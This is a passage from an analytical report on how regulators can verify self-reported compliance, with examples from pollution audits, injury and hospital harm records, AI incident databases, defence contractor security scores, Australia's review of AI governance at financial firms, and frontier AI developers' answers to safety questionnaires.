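The economic theory behind such policies comes from Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. A firm that has broken a rule can report itself and pay a certain penalty, or stay silent and risk a larger one. If the firm cares only about the average cost, it reports when

penalty after reporting ≤ chance of detection × penalty if caught

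Suppose the penalty for hiding a violation is $10 million, and the regulator inspects 20% of plants and finds every violation at the plants it inspects. Hiding a violation then costs a plant $2 million on average, so reporting it saves the plant money if reporting costs $1.5 million but not if it costs $3 million.

Kaplow and Shavell show that self-reporting can save a regulator effort without weakening deterrence. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 plants, 300 have broken a rule. Without self-reporting, the regulator inspects 200 plants, and each violator can expect to pay $2 million. If the regulator sets the penalty for reporting at the same $2 million, all 300 violators report, and inspecting 20% of the remaining 700 plants takes only 140 visits. Violators still pay $2 million, so plants have no more incentive to break the rule than before.

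In a version of the model with several offences of differing seriousness, the regulator does best by inspecting firms most often when they report no offence and never when they confess to the worst one. The threat of inspection persuades guilty firms to confess. For a survey of AI controls, this suggests that a regulator should check firms that claim to have every control before those that admit a weakness.

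The arrangement breaks down when detection is unlikely. With the penalty for concealment still at $10 million, the most a firm would pay in order to report falls as follows:

| Chance of detection | Most a firm would pay to report |
|---|---|
| 50% | $5 million |
| 20% | $2 million |
| 1% | $100,000 |
| 0% | Nothing |

With a 1% chance of detection, the regulator could restore the $2 million threshold only by raising the penalty for concealment to $200 million, which many firms could not pay. Lowering the penalty for reporting to $100,000 would encourage firms to report, but then breaking the rule would cost them almost nothing. Reporting also has costs that the regulator does not set, such as lawsuits and bad publicity. If these costs exceed $100,000, a firm with a 1% chance of being caught will stay silent even if the regulator offers a complete amnesty.

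Missing violations during inspections has the same effect as inspecting less often. If inspectors visit 20% of plants but notice only half of the violations, the chance of detection is 10%, and the threshold falls from $2 million to $1 million. In the old Gujarat audits, an extreme case, auditors visited often enough but seldom reported violations, so the audits added little to a plant's chance of detection.

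The theory also assumes that firms know what they have done. Kaplow and Shavell mention a firm that does not realise that a chemical it uses is on the regulated list. Such a firm reports nothing, however generous the terms, and the terms may even discourage it from finding out. Suppose a plant thinks there is a 30% chance that it is breaking a rule, and checking would cost $150,000. If it doesn't check, its expected penalty is 30% of $2 million, or $600,000. If it checks and reports whatever it finds at the $2 million rate, its expected penalty is still $600,000, but it also pays for the check, so it expects to save $150,000 by not checking.

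The regulator in this example would have to cut the penalty for reporting to $1.5 million or less to make checking worthwhile. That is a good argument for EPA's decision to give plants that audit themselves a larger reward than the minimum needed to get them to confess. Another solution is to require the check and punish firms that skip it.

### Without an air monitor

The conflict of interest in Gujarat can also arise wherever an AI developer picks and pays its own auditor. It may be worse in a market with about ten frontier developers, since an auditor that upsets one could lose a tenth of its possible clients. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, but random assignment, central payment and surprise checks would be possible for AI. They suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as it would with a company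 training large AI models.

EPA's desk checks would transfer easily too. A regulator can compare a developer's answers with the developer's answers from the previous year and its reports to other authorities. The digit test would not transfer, because it needs many figures that vary widely in size, and ten developers reporting a few incidents each would not supply them.

The main thing missing for AI is an equivalent of the air monitor. A particulate reading has a unit, a legal limit and a standard method, and a college could repeat the measurement at the same chimney a week or two later. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is to repeat a safety test that its developer reported, which an outsider can do only with access to the model. The outsider may get a different score because the developer has since changed the model or because the questions were phrased differently, so a different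 score would not necessarily show that the developer had misreported.

Repeating a test also examines only the model, not how the company is run. If a developer reports that a safety team can block a release, no measurement of the model will show whether the team has ever been free to do so. An inspector would have to rely on emails, minutes and interviews, most of which the company produces itself. Test logs with automatic timestamps are better evidence because they are harder to fake afterwards, and a regulator could check a random sample of survey answers against them.

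Without an outside measurement, the chance of detection is also likely to be low. Pollution leaves the factory, so neighbours can smell it and monitors can record it. But a developer that skips a test or ignores a worrying result may leave no outside sign unless an employee speaks up or something goes wrong. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, such a developer is near the bottom of the table, where even an amnesty may not persuade it to report.

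Developers are also more likely than factories to be unaware of the dangers they are asked to report. A factory can buy an instrument to measure how much lead leaves its chimney. If a developer's tests miss a dangerous ability in its model, the developer will report in good faith that it found none, and a regulator that repeats the same tests will miss it too.

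## Injury logs and hospital reports: why incident counts run low

Firms can also miss harm that has already happened, or notice it without realising they should report it. Regulators therefore learn of fewer incidents than occur, often far fewer. AI regulators have only begun to collect incident reports, but governments have counted workplace injuries for decades, and researchers have measured how many cases those counts miss.

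### From an event to a count

An event enters an official count only if it happens, someone notices it, someone recognises it as reportable and someone reports it:

count = events × share noticed × share recognised × share reported

Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 harmful events in a year, and 30% of the remaining events drop out at each of three steps. Staff notice 700, recognise 490 of those as reportable and report 343, so about two thirds of the events go unreported.

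*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from an AI harm to a public incident database into six steps. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and record it. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If 30% of the remaining events dropped out at each step, only about 118 of every 1,000 would enter the database.

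Penalties for not reporting AI incidents affect only the decision to report. Neither penalties nor a legal deadline, however short, can lead to reports of incidents that staff haven't noticed.

### Injuries missing from employers' records

Each year BLS collects injury data from about 165,000 private workplaces for its Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses. Employers take their answers from a log they keep for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects workplaces.

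Boden and Ozonoff's *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2008) estimated how many injuries the survey missed by comparing it with claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees. It matched individual cases in six states for 1998 to 2001, using details such as the worker's name, age and date of injury. It included only injuries serious enough to qualify for lost-time payments, which in most of these states meant more than three days off work, so minor injuries don't explain the missing cases.

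In Washington state, 200,254 of these injuries were in the compensation records and 110,312 in the survey, after weighting to represent the whole state. Both had 104,664 of them, so the survey included 52% of the injuries in the compensation records. If it also included 52% of all injuries, the total must have been about 211,000:

estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) ÷ number on both lists

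200,254 × 110,312 ÷ 104,664 ≈ 211,060

This method is called capture–recapture because biologists use it to count wild animals by marking the ones they catch, releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. In Washington, the method implies that the survey missed almost half of the injuries and that about 5,000 were on neither list.

The formula works only if the two lists are independent, meaning that being on one doesn't make an injury more or less likely to be on the other. Boden and Ozonoff expected a link, because in some workplaces the same person completes the survey and files the compensation claims, and an injury that a worker never mentions to a supervisor will rarely appear on either list. Such links make the overlap larger and the estimated total too low. Two lists alone can't show how strong the link is, so they recalculated their results assuming several different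 strengths.

| State | Share of injuries in the BLS survey, if the lists are independent | The same share, if the lists are strongly linked |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | 55% | 52% |
| West Virginia | 76% | 71% |
| Oregon | 56% | 45% |
| Wisconsin | 65% | 53% |
| New Mexico | 51% | 37% |
| Minnesota | 68% | 53% |

These figures also adjust for differences between workers and industries, which raises Washington's from 52% to 55%. Across the six states, the survey missed almost 340,000 injuries if the lists were independent and more than 610,000 if they were strongly linked. The evidence that the survey undercounted injuries is therefore much stronger than any single estimate of the undercount's size.

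The undercount also distorts comparisons. If West Virginia and New Mexico had the same true injury rate, West Virginia's published rate would have been about 50% higher because its employers reported a larger share of injuries. Pierce, Nestoriak and Boden later used the method to study what makes reporting differ in *Using Capture‐Recapture Analysis to Identify Factors Associated with Differential Reporting*. A statistical office can use such analysis to decide where its count most needs checking.

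### Why injuries don't reach the log

Boden and Ozonoff give several explanations that don't involve dishonesty. The person who keeps the log usually does it as a minor part of their job, and may not know the rules or hear about injuries on other shifts. Some employers wrongly assume that only injuries that qualify for compensation belong in the log. Injured workers also have little reason to check the log, because they lose no benefits if the employer leaves out their injuries.

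Incentives may also keep counts low. Employers may fear that a high injury rate will bring an OSHA inspection. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009) examined the accuracy of employers' records, and a US Department of Labor statement on the findings mentions worker intimidation and other disincentives to report. A bonus for a low injury rate is one such disincentive, since a worker who reports a bad back may cost the whole team money.

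About a third of the health providers GAO surveyed said they had faced pressure to withhold treatment so that a company could avoid filing a report, according to ProgramBusiness' *OSHA Should Improve Safety Checks*. Withholding treatment does more damage than leaving an injury out of the log, because it also leaves no medical record for an auditor to check later.

OSHA audited some employers' records, but its checks were weak. EHS Today's *OSHA*, an article about GAO's findings, reports that the audits took place about two years after the injuries, when many of the workers had left. OSHA didn't always require inspectors to interview workers, although they were the only source independent of the employer. An inspector who only compares the employer's documents with each other will miss any injury left out of all of them.

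### Harm that hospital staff did not report

The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) avoided this problem in hospitals by starting with patients' medical records instead of incident reports. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), reviewers examined the records of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Physicians identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems included these events.

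The hospitals gave information on 293 events and had incident reports for 40 of them, or 14%. Staff had reported only two of the 18 events that led to permanent disability or death.

Hospital administrators said that staff had not reported 62% of all events because they did not see them as reportable. In some cases there was no obvious error, the harm was a known side effect, or similar events happened often. Another 25% were the kind of event that staff usually reported but had missed this time. Administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would file the report.

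The losses at the two stages multiply. Staff would normally have recognised about 38% of the events as reportable, and they reported about 36% of those, so only about 14% of all the events were reported. The total would have risen only to 38% if staff had reported every event they recognised, and only to 36% if they had recognised every event but remained as reluctant or forgetful about filing reports.

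Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. Falls happen at a definite moment, and hospitals often run campaigns to prevent them, whereas infections develop slowly and may seem routine. The same difference probably affects the reporting of AI incidents, since a crash by a self-driving car is much easier to recognise than a chatbot's gradual influence on a vulnerable user.

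HHS OIG repeated the exercise with 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. It also checked whether hospitals had reported the events they captured to CMS and states (*Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, 2025).

| Stage | Events |
|---|---|
| Harm events for which hospitals answered | 266 |
| Recorded in a hospital's incident reporting or surveillance system | 94 |
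| Of those recorded, events that the hospital had to report to an authority | 15 |
| Reported to an authority as required | 5 |

The rules covered only 15 of the 94 events, so the other 79 weren't underreported. But hospitals failed to report ten of the 15, including two that contributed to patients' deaths. Some staff wrongly believed that an infection didn't meet the official definition. The true reporting rate was probably below one in three, since some events that hospitals never recorded may also have been reportable.

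The two studies also show that trends in incident counts can be misleading. Hospitals had recorded 40 harm events in the 2008 sample and 94 in the 2018 sample, which was almost the same size, but the share of patients harmed was 27% in 2008 and 25% in 2018. Some of the increase in recorded events came from a broader measure, because the second study counted events found by surveillance systems as well as those in incident reports. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that reviews of medical records had flagged 54% of the 94 events.

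### Near misses in aviation

In the United States, NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential way for pilots and air traffic controllers to report near misses and other hazards. NASA does not regulate aviation, and it removes identifying details before sharing the reports. These safeguards matter because people in aviation have reasons not to report incidents. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a paper on a combined dataset of aviation accidents, cites interviews in which pilots operating in Greece said that fear of blame and career damage discouraged them from reporting.

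Confidential reporting schemes can provide many lessons about what causes incidents, but they can't show how often incidents happen. If three pilots describe the same confusing runway sign, the airport has good reason to replace it, however many others it confused. But if nine pilots describe it the following year, nobody can tell from the reports whether more pilots misread the sign or a larger share of those who did reported it. Treating the totals as a safety score would also give organisations a reason to discourage reports.

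### Two lists of AI incidents

A regulator could try to estimate the number of missing AI incidents with capture–recapture. Suppose that 1,000 incidents occur in a year. Developers report 200 to the regulator, a public database lists 300, and 60 are on both lists. The estimated total is 200 × 300 ÷ 60, or 1,000, which is correct because the lists in this example are independent.

Now suppose that both lists come from news stories, and journalists cover only 400 of the 1,000 incidents. The first list includes half of those 400, and the second includes three quarters. The lists still contain 200 and 300 incidents, but they now share 150. The formula gives 200 × 300 ÷ 150, or 400, which matches the number of incidents in the news but misses the 600 that no journalist covered.

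The estimate can also be too high. If the original lists share 60 incidents but describe some of them so differently that an analyst matches only 40, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,500.

Chance can also change the estimate a lot when there are few incidents. If frontier developers report six incidents, a second source lists five and two are on both lists, the formula gives a total of 15. If only one is on both lists, it gives 30. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) mentions Chapman's correction for small numbers, which adds one to each of the three figures and subtracts one from the result. This lowers the estimates to 13 and 20. However, it doesn't correct for dependence between the lists, and Theodoro notes that the method always rests on an assumption the data can't test.

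The best-known public databases of AI incidents are far from independent of one another. Mengesha and colleagues report that in 2026 the AI Incident Database (AIID), which takes submissions from volunteers, held 1,460 incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards that could have led to incidents. Both rely mostly on news articles, and their sources probably overlap heavily. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) combined entries from these two databases and a third, AIAAIC, and could represent every entry with a media article.

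Applying the formula to any two of these databases would repeat the mistake in the example. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* makes no such estimate for aviation because the compilations that would form the second list had already supplied data for the first. A better second list for AI would come from sources journalists don't use, such as insurance claims or hospital records.

### What the public databases cover

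California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days, which provides a rare chance to check a public database. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared those reports with AIID's incidents involving autonomous vehicles from January 2019 to February 2025. AIID never had more than four incidents in a month, while California had as many as 22 reports. The monthly counts had a correlation of 0.12, which rose only to 0.20 after allowing for delays in news coverage.

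Some of the difference is reasonable, since California's records include minor damage, such as a scraped bumper, that newspapers would rarely report. But AIID's numbers barely rose and fell with California's, which means AIID was not missing a constant share of collisions. A regulator therefore could not correct AIID's count by multiplying it by a fixed number.

A larger database doesn't necessarily have better coverage. Mengesha and colleagues searched for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor returned 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The monitor groups articles published within four days of one another, so later coverage of the same event can become a new entry.

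They also estimated, mainly from figures published by OpenAI, that chatbots responded this way in about 4 million American conversations in 2025. That estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behaved like OpenAI's, so it could be far off. It also counts conversations, whereas the three cases involved actual suicide, murder or self-harm. Still, a database built from news stories can't measure a harm that mostly happens in private.

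The number of entries also depends on a few people. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of AIID's incidents. If one of them stopped submitting, the count might fall and make AI appear safer. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media, and that almost all of their submissions come from reports in English.

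*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, points out that growing public interest in AI brings in more incident reports, while incidents that have become routine may stop making the news. According to the paper, the second effect is probably much stronger, so incident databases would miss more as AI spreads.

Incident counts are also unreliable for comparing companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects failures of AI agents, finds that companies with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible in its records. A developer that looks hard for problems and publishes them can therefore appear more dangerous than one that does neither.

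### Measuring detection beside the count

Suppose a regulator receives 20 incident reports one year and 40 the next. If developers reported 20% of incidents in the first year and 50% in the second, the true number fell from 100 to 80. If they reported 20% in both years, it doubled from 100 to 200. The regulator can't tell which happened without an estimate of the share reported.

Checking a validation sample of the reports can reveal false reports but not missing ones. To find missing reports, the regulator has to start with a random sample of the underlying activity, as HHS OIG did. For an AI developer, outside reviewers could search a sample of system logs and security alerts for reportable incidents, then check how many the developer had reported.

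Even then, the answer would be approximate. If reviewers found 40 incidents and the developers had reported 20 of them, the estimated reporting rate would be 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%. With 40 reports in total, the number of incidents could be from about 62 to 114, so the regulator couldn't be sure that the number had fallen from 100. The reviewers would also miss any incident that left no trace in the logs, just as HHS OIG's physicians could find only harm that appeared in a patient's records.

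The regulator also needs to know how much people use the systems, because the number of harmful responses can rise while the rate falls. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots responded harmfully to Americans seeking help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But the total number of conversations in which Americans sought this help tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a harmful response fell from 60% to 33%.

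## Self-scores checked by inspectors

Reviewers who search a firm's records for unreported incidents could also check whether the firm's claimed controls are working. American defence contractors give themselves a numerical score for computer security, so the error is easy to calculate when an outsider scores the same contractor. Australia's financial regulator had no such score for AI governance, so it read firms' internal documents and met some of the firms to ask about the documents.

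### How defence contractors score themselves

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, requires contractors that hold its sensitive but unclassified information to follow NIST SP 800-171, a security standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology with 110 requirements. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it doesn't meet, depending on how serious the gap is. The lowest possible score is −203. A contractor that misses 23 of the five-point requirements scores below zero even if it meets the other 87.

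Contractors repeat the assessment every three years and affirm each year that they still comply, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). They file the result in a government database, where contracting officers check for it. The department that receives the score also awards the contracts, so contractors have a reason to score themselves generously.

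In 2019 the department's inspector general audited a small number of contractors and found that they did not consistently apply the required controls. Some had weak passwords or did not use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The contractors had agreed to these controls in their contracts, so the audit found a gap between documented and actual practice.

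The department responded to such weaknesses with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, under which outsiders would check many of the scores. The law firms Morgan Lewis (2026) and Greenberg Traurig (2025) describe the original plan.

| Level | Security requirements | Who was to assess the contractor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic controls | The contractor itself |
| 2 | The 110 in NIST SP 800-171 | Usually an authorised private organisation |
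| 3 | The same 110 and 24 more | Government assessors |

The department expected about 37% of its contractors to need Level 2, and nearly all of those to need an outside assessment. Self-assessment became a condition of new contracts in November 2025, and outside assessment was due to follow on 10 November 2026.

The Department of War suspended the second phase on 13 July 2026, before it had started, according to its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). A companion memo directed contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from solicitations and existing contracts, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). Contractors still have to protect the data and score themselves, and the government still assesses a selected few of them.

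A task force is reviewing the programme. More than half of the about 1,100 responses to its request for comments supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. One option was to restart the second phase with a narrower scope, but Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security company's blog post, notes that the department had not approved any changes or set a new deadline.

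### Whether outside checks cost too much

One of the two main reasons the department's officials gave for the suspension was a shortage of assessors. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* reports their estimate that more than 100,000 contractors would eventually need an assessment. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports that there were only around 100 third-party assessors in May 2026. With an assessment due every three years, each assessor would have had to complete about 330 a year, or more than one every working day. Even an organisation with several teams would struggle to do that properly.

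The other reason was the cost of compliance, which the Small Business Administration put at up to $600,000 for a small firm, according to GovConWire. That figure seems to combine the cost of meeting the standard with the cost of being assessed. Hive Systems reports that commenters often complained about software licences, specialised systems and documentation. A contractor needs most of these to meet the standard, which its contracts already require, so dropping the outside assessment saves it only the assessor's fee and the time spent preparing. If contractors save much more than that, some must be leaving out controls they had promised.

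### The MORSECORP settlement

The clearest documented case of a wrong score involves MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor that worked for the Army and Air Force. The dates below come mainly from the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, which lists the facts the company admitted.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | The company filed a score of 104 |
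| July 2022 | An outside consultant told it that the score was really −142 |
| January 2023 | Its head of security sued under a whistleblower law |
| March 2023 | The government served a subpoena |
| June 2023 | The company corrected its score |
| March 2025 | The government announced the $4.6 million settlement |

A score of 104 means that a contractor has lost six of the 313 points available, and a score of −142 means that it has lost 252. Since no requirement is worth more than five points, MORSECORP must have failed at least 51 of the 110 requirements.

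It is hard to see how a nearly perfect system could have deteriorated that far in the 18 months between the two scores. MORSECORP also admitted that it had not fully implemented the controls at any time from January 2018 to February 2023. Until January 2021, when it filed the first score, it had no consolidated written plan describing its systems and how it protected them. The admitted facts don't settle whether anyone deliberately inflated that score.

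The wrong score stayed in the government's records for 29 months, including 11 months after the consultant told the company it was wrong. The outside assessment did not correct the records because only the company received the result. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes this as the first such settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its score after a lower outside assessment. The precedent should make contractors quicker to report bad results, but it may also make some reluctant to commission an assessment they would have to act on.

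The whistleblower received $851,000 of the settlement. Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* identifies him as the company's head of security, so he was unusually well placed to bring a case. A contractor is much less likely to end up in court if its security staff stay loyal or don't know the true score, and one that overstated its score by ten points would hardly be worth suing.

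MORSECORP's error of 246 points can't be taken as typical. By April 2025 the Department of Justice had reached nine settlements under the cyber-fraud initiative it announced in 2021, three of them about NIST controls, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). Three cases among so many contractors are almost no evidence of how common wrong scores are, because the number of settlements depends on how many insiders come forward and how many cases the government pursues.

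### Higher scores and less confidence in them

Contractors have doubts about their own scores. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports a survey of 302 contractors for CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services. The average score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51 in 2026, while the share of contractors who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%.

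The average score of 51 is 59 points below what the contracts require, so many contractors were willing to admit to weaknesses, at least to a survey company. The fall in confidence is harder to explain. The survey took place in May, two months before the suspension, so the suspension can't have caused it. Contractors still expected outside assessors from November, and some had probably looked more closely at their own evidence and found it weak. If so, the prospect of an inspection made respondents more realistic. A change in who answered the survey could also explain some of the fall.

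The survey can't measure how inaccurate the scores are, because a contractor that doubts its score may still have got it right. To measure that, someone would have to assess a random sample of contractors and compare the results with the scores they filed.

### How the Australian regulator looked behind the answers

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) examined AI governance at 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms that it licenses. ASIC's *Beware the gap* (2024) covers 624 uses of AI that affected consumers and that the firms were running or developing in December 2023. ASIC asked each firm about its risks and controls and requested supporting documents, including strategies, policies and procedures. In June 2024 it met 12 of the firms to ask further questions.

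ASIC then compared how mature each firm's governance was with how much it used AI. The most mature firms had a central body that oversaw AI and reported to the board, while the least mature had no arrangements specific to AI.

| | Limited AI use | Significant AI use |
|---|---|---|
| More mature governance | 4 firms | 8 firms |
| Less mature governance | 9 firms | 2 firms |

ASIC was most worried about the two firms with significant AI use and immature governance. Both were fairly small and neither used generative AI, so a regulator that concentrated on large banks and chatbots would have missed them. ASIC also expected the problem to grow. Fourteen of the 23 firms planned to use more AI, and 13 of those were planning or making governance improvements, but only one appeared to have finished them before expanding its use of AI.

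One firm used an AI model from an outside supplier to help decide who could borrow. About ten months after the model went live, an internal report to a senior committee described it as a "black box" that the firm had developed with "limited understanding" of the supplier's platform. The firm kept using the model for several more months, then replaced it with a simpler one. The firm had no overall AI strategy and had not rated the risk of any of its AI uses, yet it planned to expand them.

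### What a tick box would have recorded

Several of ASIC's findings concern controls that a firm could truthfully have claimed on a form.

| Question on an imaginary form | The firm's likely answer | What ASIC found |
|---|---|---|
| Do people oversee your AI models? | Yes | At some firms a person made each decision, while at others people only tested the model from time to time |
| Do you keep a register of models? | Yes | One firm discovered models missing from its register while answering ASIC |
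| Must staff consider telling customers about AI? | Yes | One firm had not applied this rule to models already in use |
| Do you check that models still work after changes? | Yes | One firm had no time to test thoroughly when a supplier recalibrated its scores |

The question about people overseeing AI is the most troubling for survey designers, because firms can answer it honestly and mean very different things. Most firms told ASIC that most of their models had a "human in the loop", but they used the phrase for very different arrangements. The firm that had not applied its disclosure rule to older models explained, "It wasn't in our process then; it is now", which shows how a documented practice can be genuine and still not cover most of a firm's systems.

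Some firms needed extra time to list their AI uses, which made ASIC suspect that they had no complete inventory. A survey team that received the same list a month late would probably have recorded only the number of uses.

In Britain, the FCA published its examples of good practice and areas for improvement in October 2026. It drew on supervisory work, industry discussions and its AI Lab, where firms can test AI systems with the regulator's support. A bank can use such examples to see what acceptable monitoring looks like, whereas the British survey shows only how many firms reported monitoring. But the examples can't show how common a failing is. The FCA's sources also cover different firms, since supervisors choose whom to examine, while firms apply to join the AI Lab and are probably keener on AI than most.

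### The limits of inspection

ASIC chose firms it thought were likely to use AI, and it warns that the sample was not representative. Governance lagged behind AI at two of the 23 firms (9%), but that share can't be applied to Australian financial firms in general. A random sample would include more small firms, which might raise the share, but also more firms with little or no AI, which would lower it. Even if ASIC had picked the 23 at random, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 27%.

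Inspections are also slow. ASIC published its findings ten months after the date they described, a long delay given that a fifth of the AI uses were still in development. At firms with many AI uses, it examined only some, and it did not test whether any model had treated customers badly. The review therefore covers how well firms were prepared to control AI, but not whether their controls worked.

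The findings depend heavily on the inspectors' skill. Very few firms mentioned on their own that a model might treat some groups of customers unfairly, but more showed that they had considered the risk once ASIC asked about it directly. An inspector who didn't know to ask would have wrongly recorded a weakness at those firms. Inspectors can also miss a real weakness, because a firm may put together a plausible answer after hearing the question. ASIC also relied on judgment to place firms by maturity, and a second team might have placed borderline firms differently, as happened in repeat interviews about factory management.

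Inspectors also can read only what a firm has written down. ASIC learned about the faulty credit model from a frank internal report, and would have had more trouble catching a firm whose staff had never written one. This is a particular problem when inspecting AI developers, whose lawyers may advise staff to be careful about what they put in writing.

### Choosing some firms at random

A regulator does not have to choose between surveying many firms and inspecting a few. It can survey everyone and then inspect a validation sample, a random subset of the answers. Suppose 1,000 firms reply to a survey, and 800 of them say that they monitor their AI systems continuously. Inspectors visit 100 of those 800 and 50 of the other 200, all picked by lot. They find records of monitoring at 60 of the first group and at five of the second:

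estimated share = 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%

The survey alone would have given 80%. The corrected estimate could be off by about eight points in either direction by chance, which is much less than the 30-point error it corrects. The regulator should also sample some of the firms that never replied, if it has the power to inspect them, because otherwise the correction doesn't account for nonresponse.

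Random selection still allows inspectors to concentrate on firms they suspect. Suppose they visit half of 40 suspect firms and find poor controls at 12, then visit 5% of the other 960 firms and find poor controls at six. Of the 68 firms visited, 26% have poor controls. But each suspect firm visited represents two firms, and each of the others represents 20, so the estimate for all 1,000 firms is (12 × 2) + (6 × 20) = 144, or about 14%. This calculation works only if the inspectors choose firms at random within each group and record each firm's chance of selection.

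This also weakens the argument that America has too few assessors, because they could measure the accuracy of the scores even though certifying 100,000 contractors would overwhelm them. If contractors' errors typically differ from the average error by about 60 points, 400 randomly chosen assessments would measure that average to within about six points. Each of the 100 or so existing assessors would need to do about four. Sampling would not serve the main purpose of certification, which was to make each contractor secure.

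Inspectors can save time within each firm in the same way, by checking a random sample of its claims. If a contractor claims to meet all 110 requirements but fails 11 of them, an assessor who checks 20 at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. For frontier developers, sampling claims is more useful than sampling firms, because a regulator could visit every developer. The regulator would choose the claims at random and tell the developer which ones only when the inspectors arrive.

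## Questionnaires that frontier AI developers answer by choice

Frontier developers already answer questions about their safety practices from organisations that have no power to inspect them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, sends developers a questionnaire and grades them. The OECD runs another questionnaire at the request of the G7. Both publish the answers under the companies' names, so customers and competitors can see any weakness a developer admits.

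### Who answers the Future of Life Institute

The institute publishes an index of leading AI companies about twice a year. Its staff gather evidence on each company, mostly from public documents, and a panel of outside experts uses it to assign letter grades in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. A company's overall score is the average of its six grades, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

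The Future of Life Institute uses a questionnaire to fill gaps in the public evidence for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It emailed 35 questions to companies on 20 April, although the published copy has only 34. Sixteen of these concern whistleblowing, six external testing before a model's release, three the use of models inside the company, and nine safety practices and teams. Most offer a choice of answers with room for comments, and companies may skip any question.

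In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute received answers from OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai. Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them that winter. In 2026, Meta answered, but xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. The panel also graded the companies that did not answer, so readers can compare the two groups' scores. The averages below use scores from the summer 2025, winter 2025 and 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*.

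| Edition | Companies that answered | Their mean score | Mean score of the silent companies | Mean score of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 3 of 7 | 1.32 | 1.46 | 1.40 |
| Winter 2025 | 5 of 8 | 1.87 | 1.03 | 1.56 |
| Summer 2026 | 5 of 9 | 1.83 | 0.58 | 1.27 |

In 2026, the five respondents' scores averaged 1.83, just below a C, while the average for all nine developers was 1.27, about a D+. Using only the respondents' scores would therefore have overstated the average by 0.56. The formula for nonresponse bias gives the same result, 4/9 × (1.83 − 0.58), where 0.58 is the average for the four nonrespondents.

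The bias also hid a decline in scores. Between winter 2025 and summer 2026, the mean for the eight companies graded in both editions fell from 1.56 to 1.39, but the respondents' mean hardly changed. xAI stopped answering just as its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65, so the respondents' mean excluded its lower score.

In summer 2025 the bias was slightly reversed, because the companies that did not respond included Anthropic, which ranked first. A regulator that treated silence as a sign of poor safety would have been wrong about the top-ranked company. With so few companies, a single legal department's decision can reverse the bias.

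### Whether answering raises the grade

Part of the gap in 2026 could come from the grading, because answering the survey is one of the ten indicators in the information sharing area. If the graders weighted those ten equally, answering would add at most 4.3 ÷ 60, or about 0.07 points, to a company's overall score. The institute let each grader choose the weights, but the direct effect on the score is probably small compared with the 1.25-point gap.

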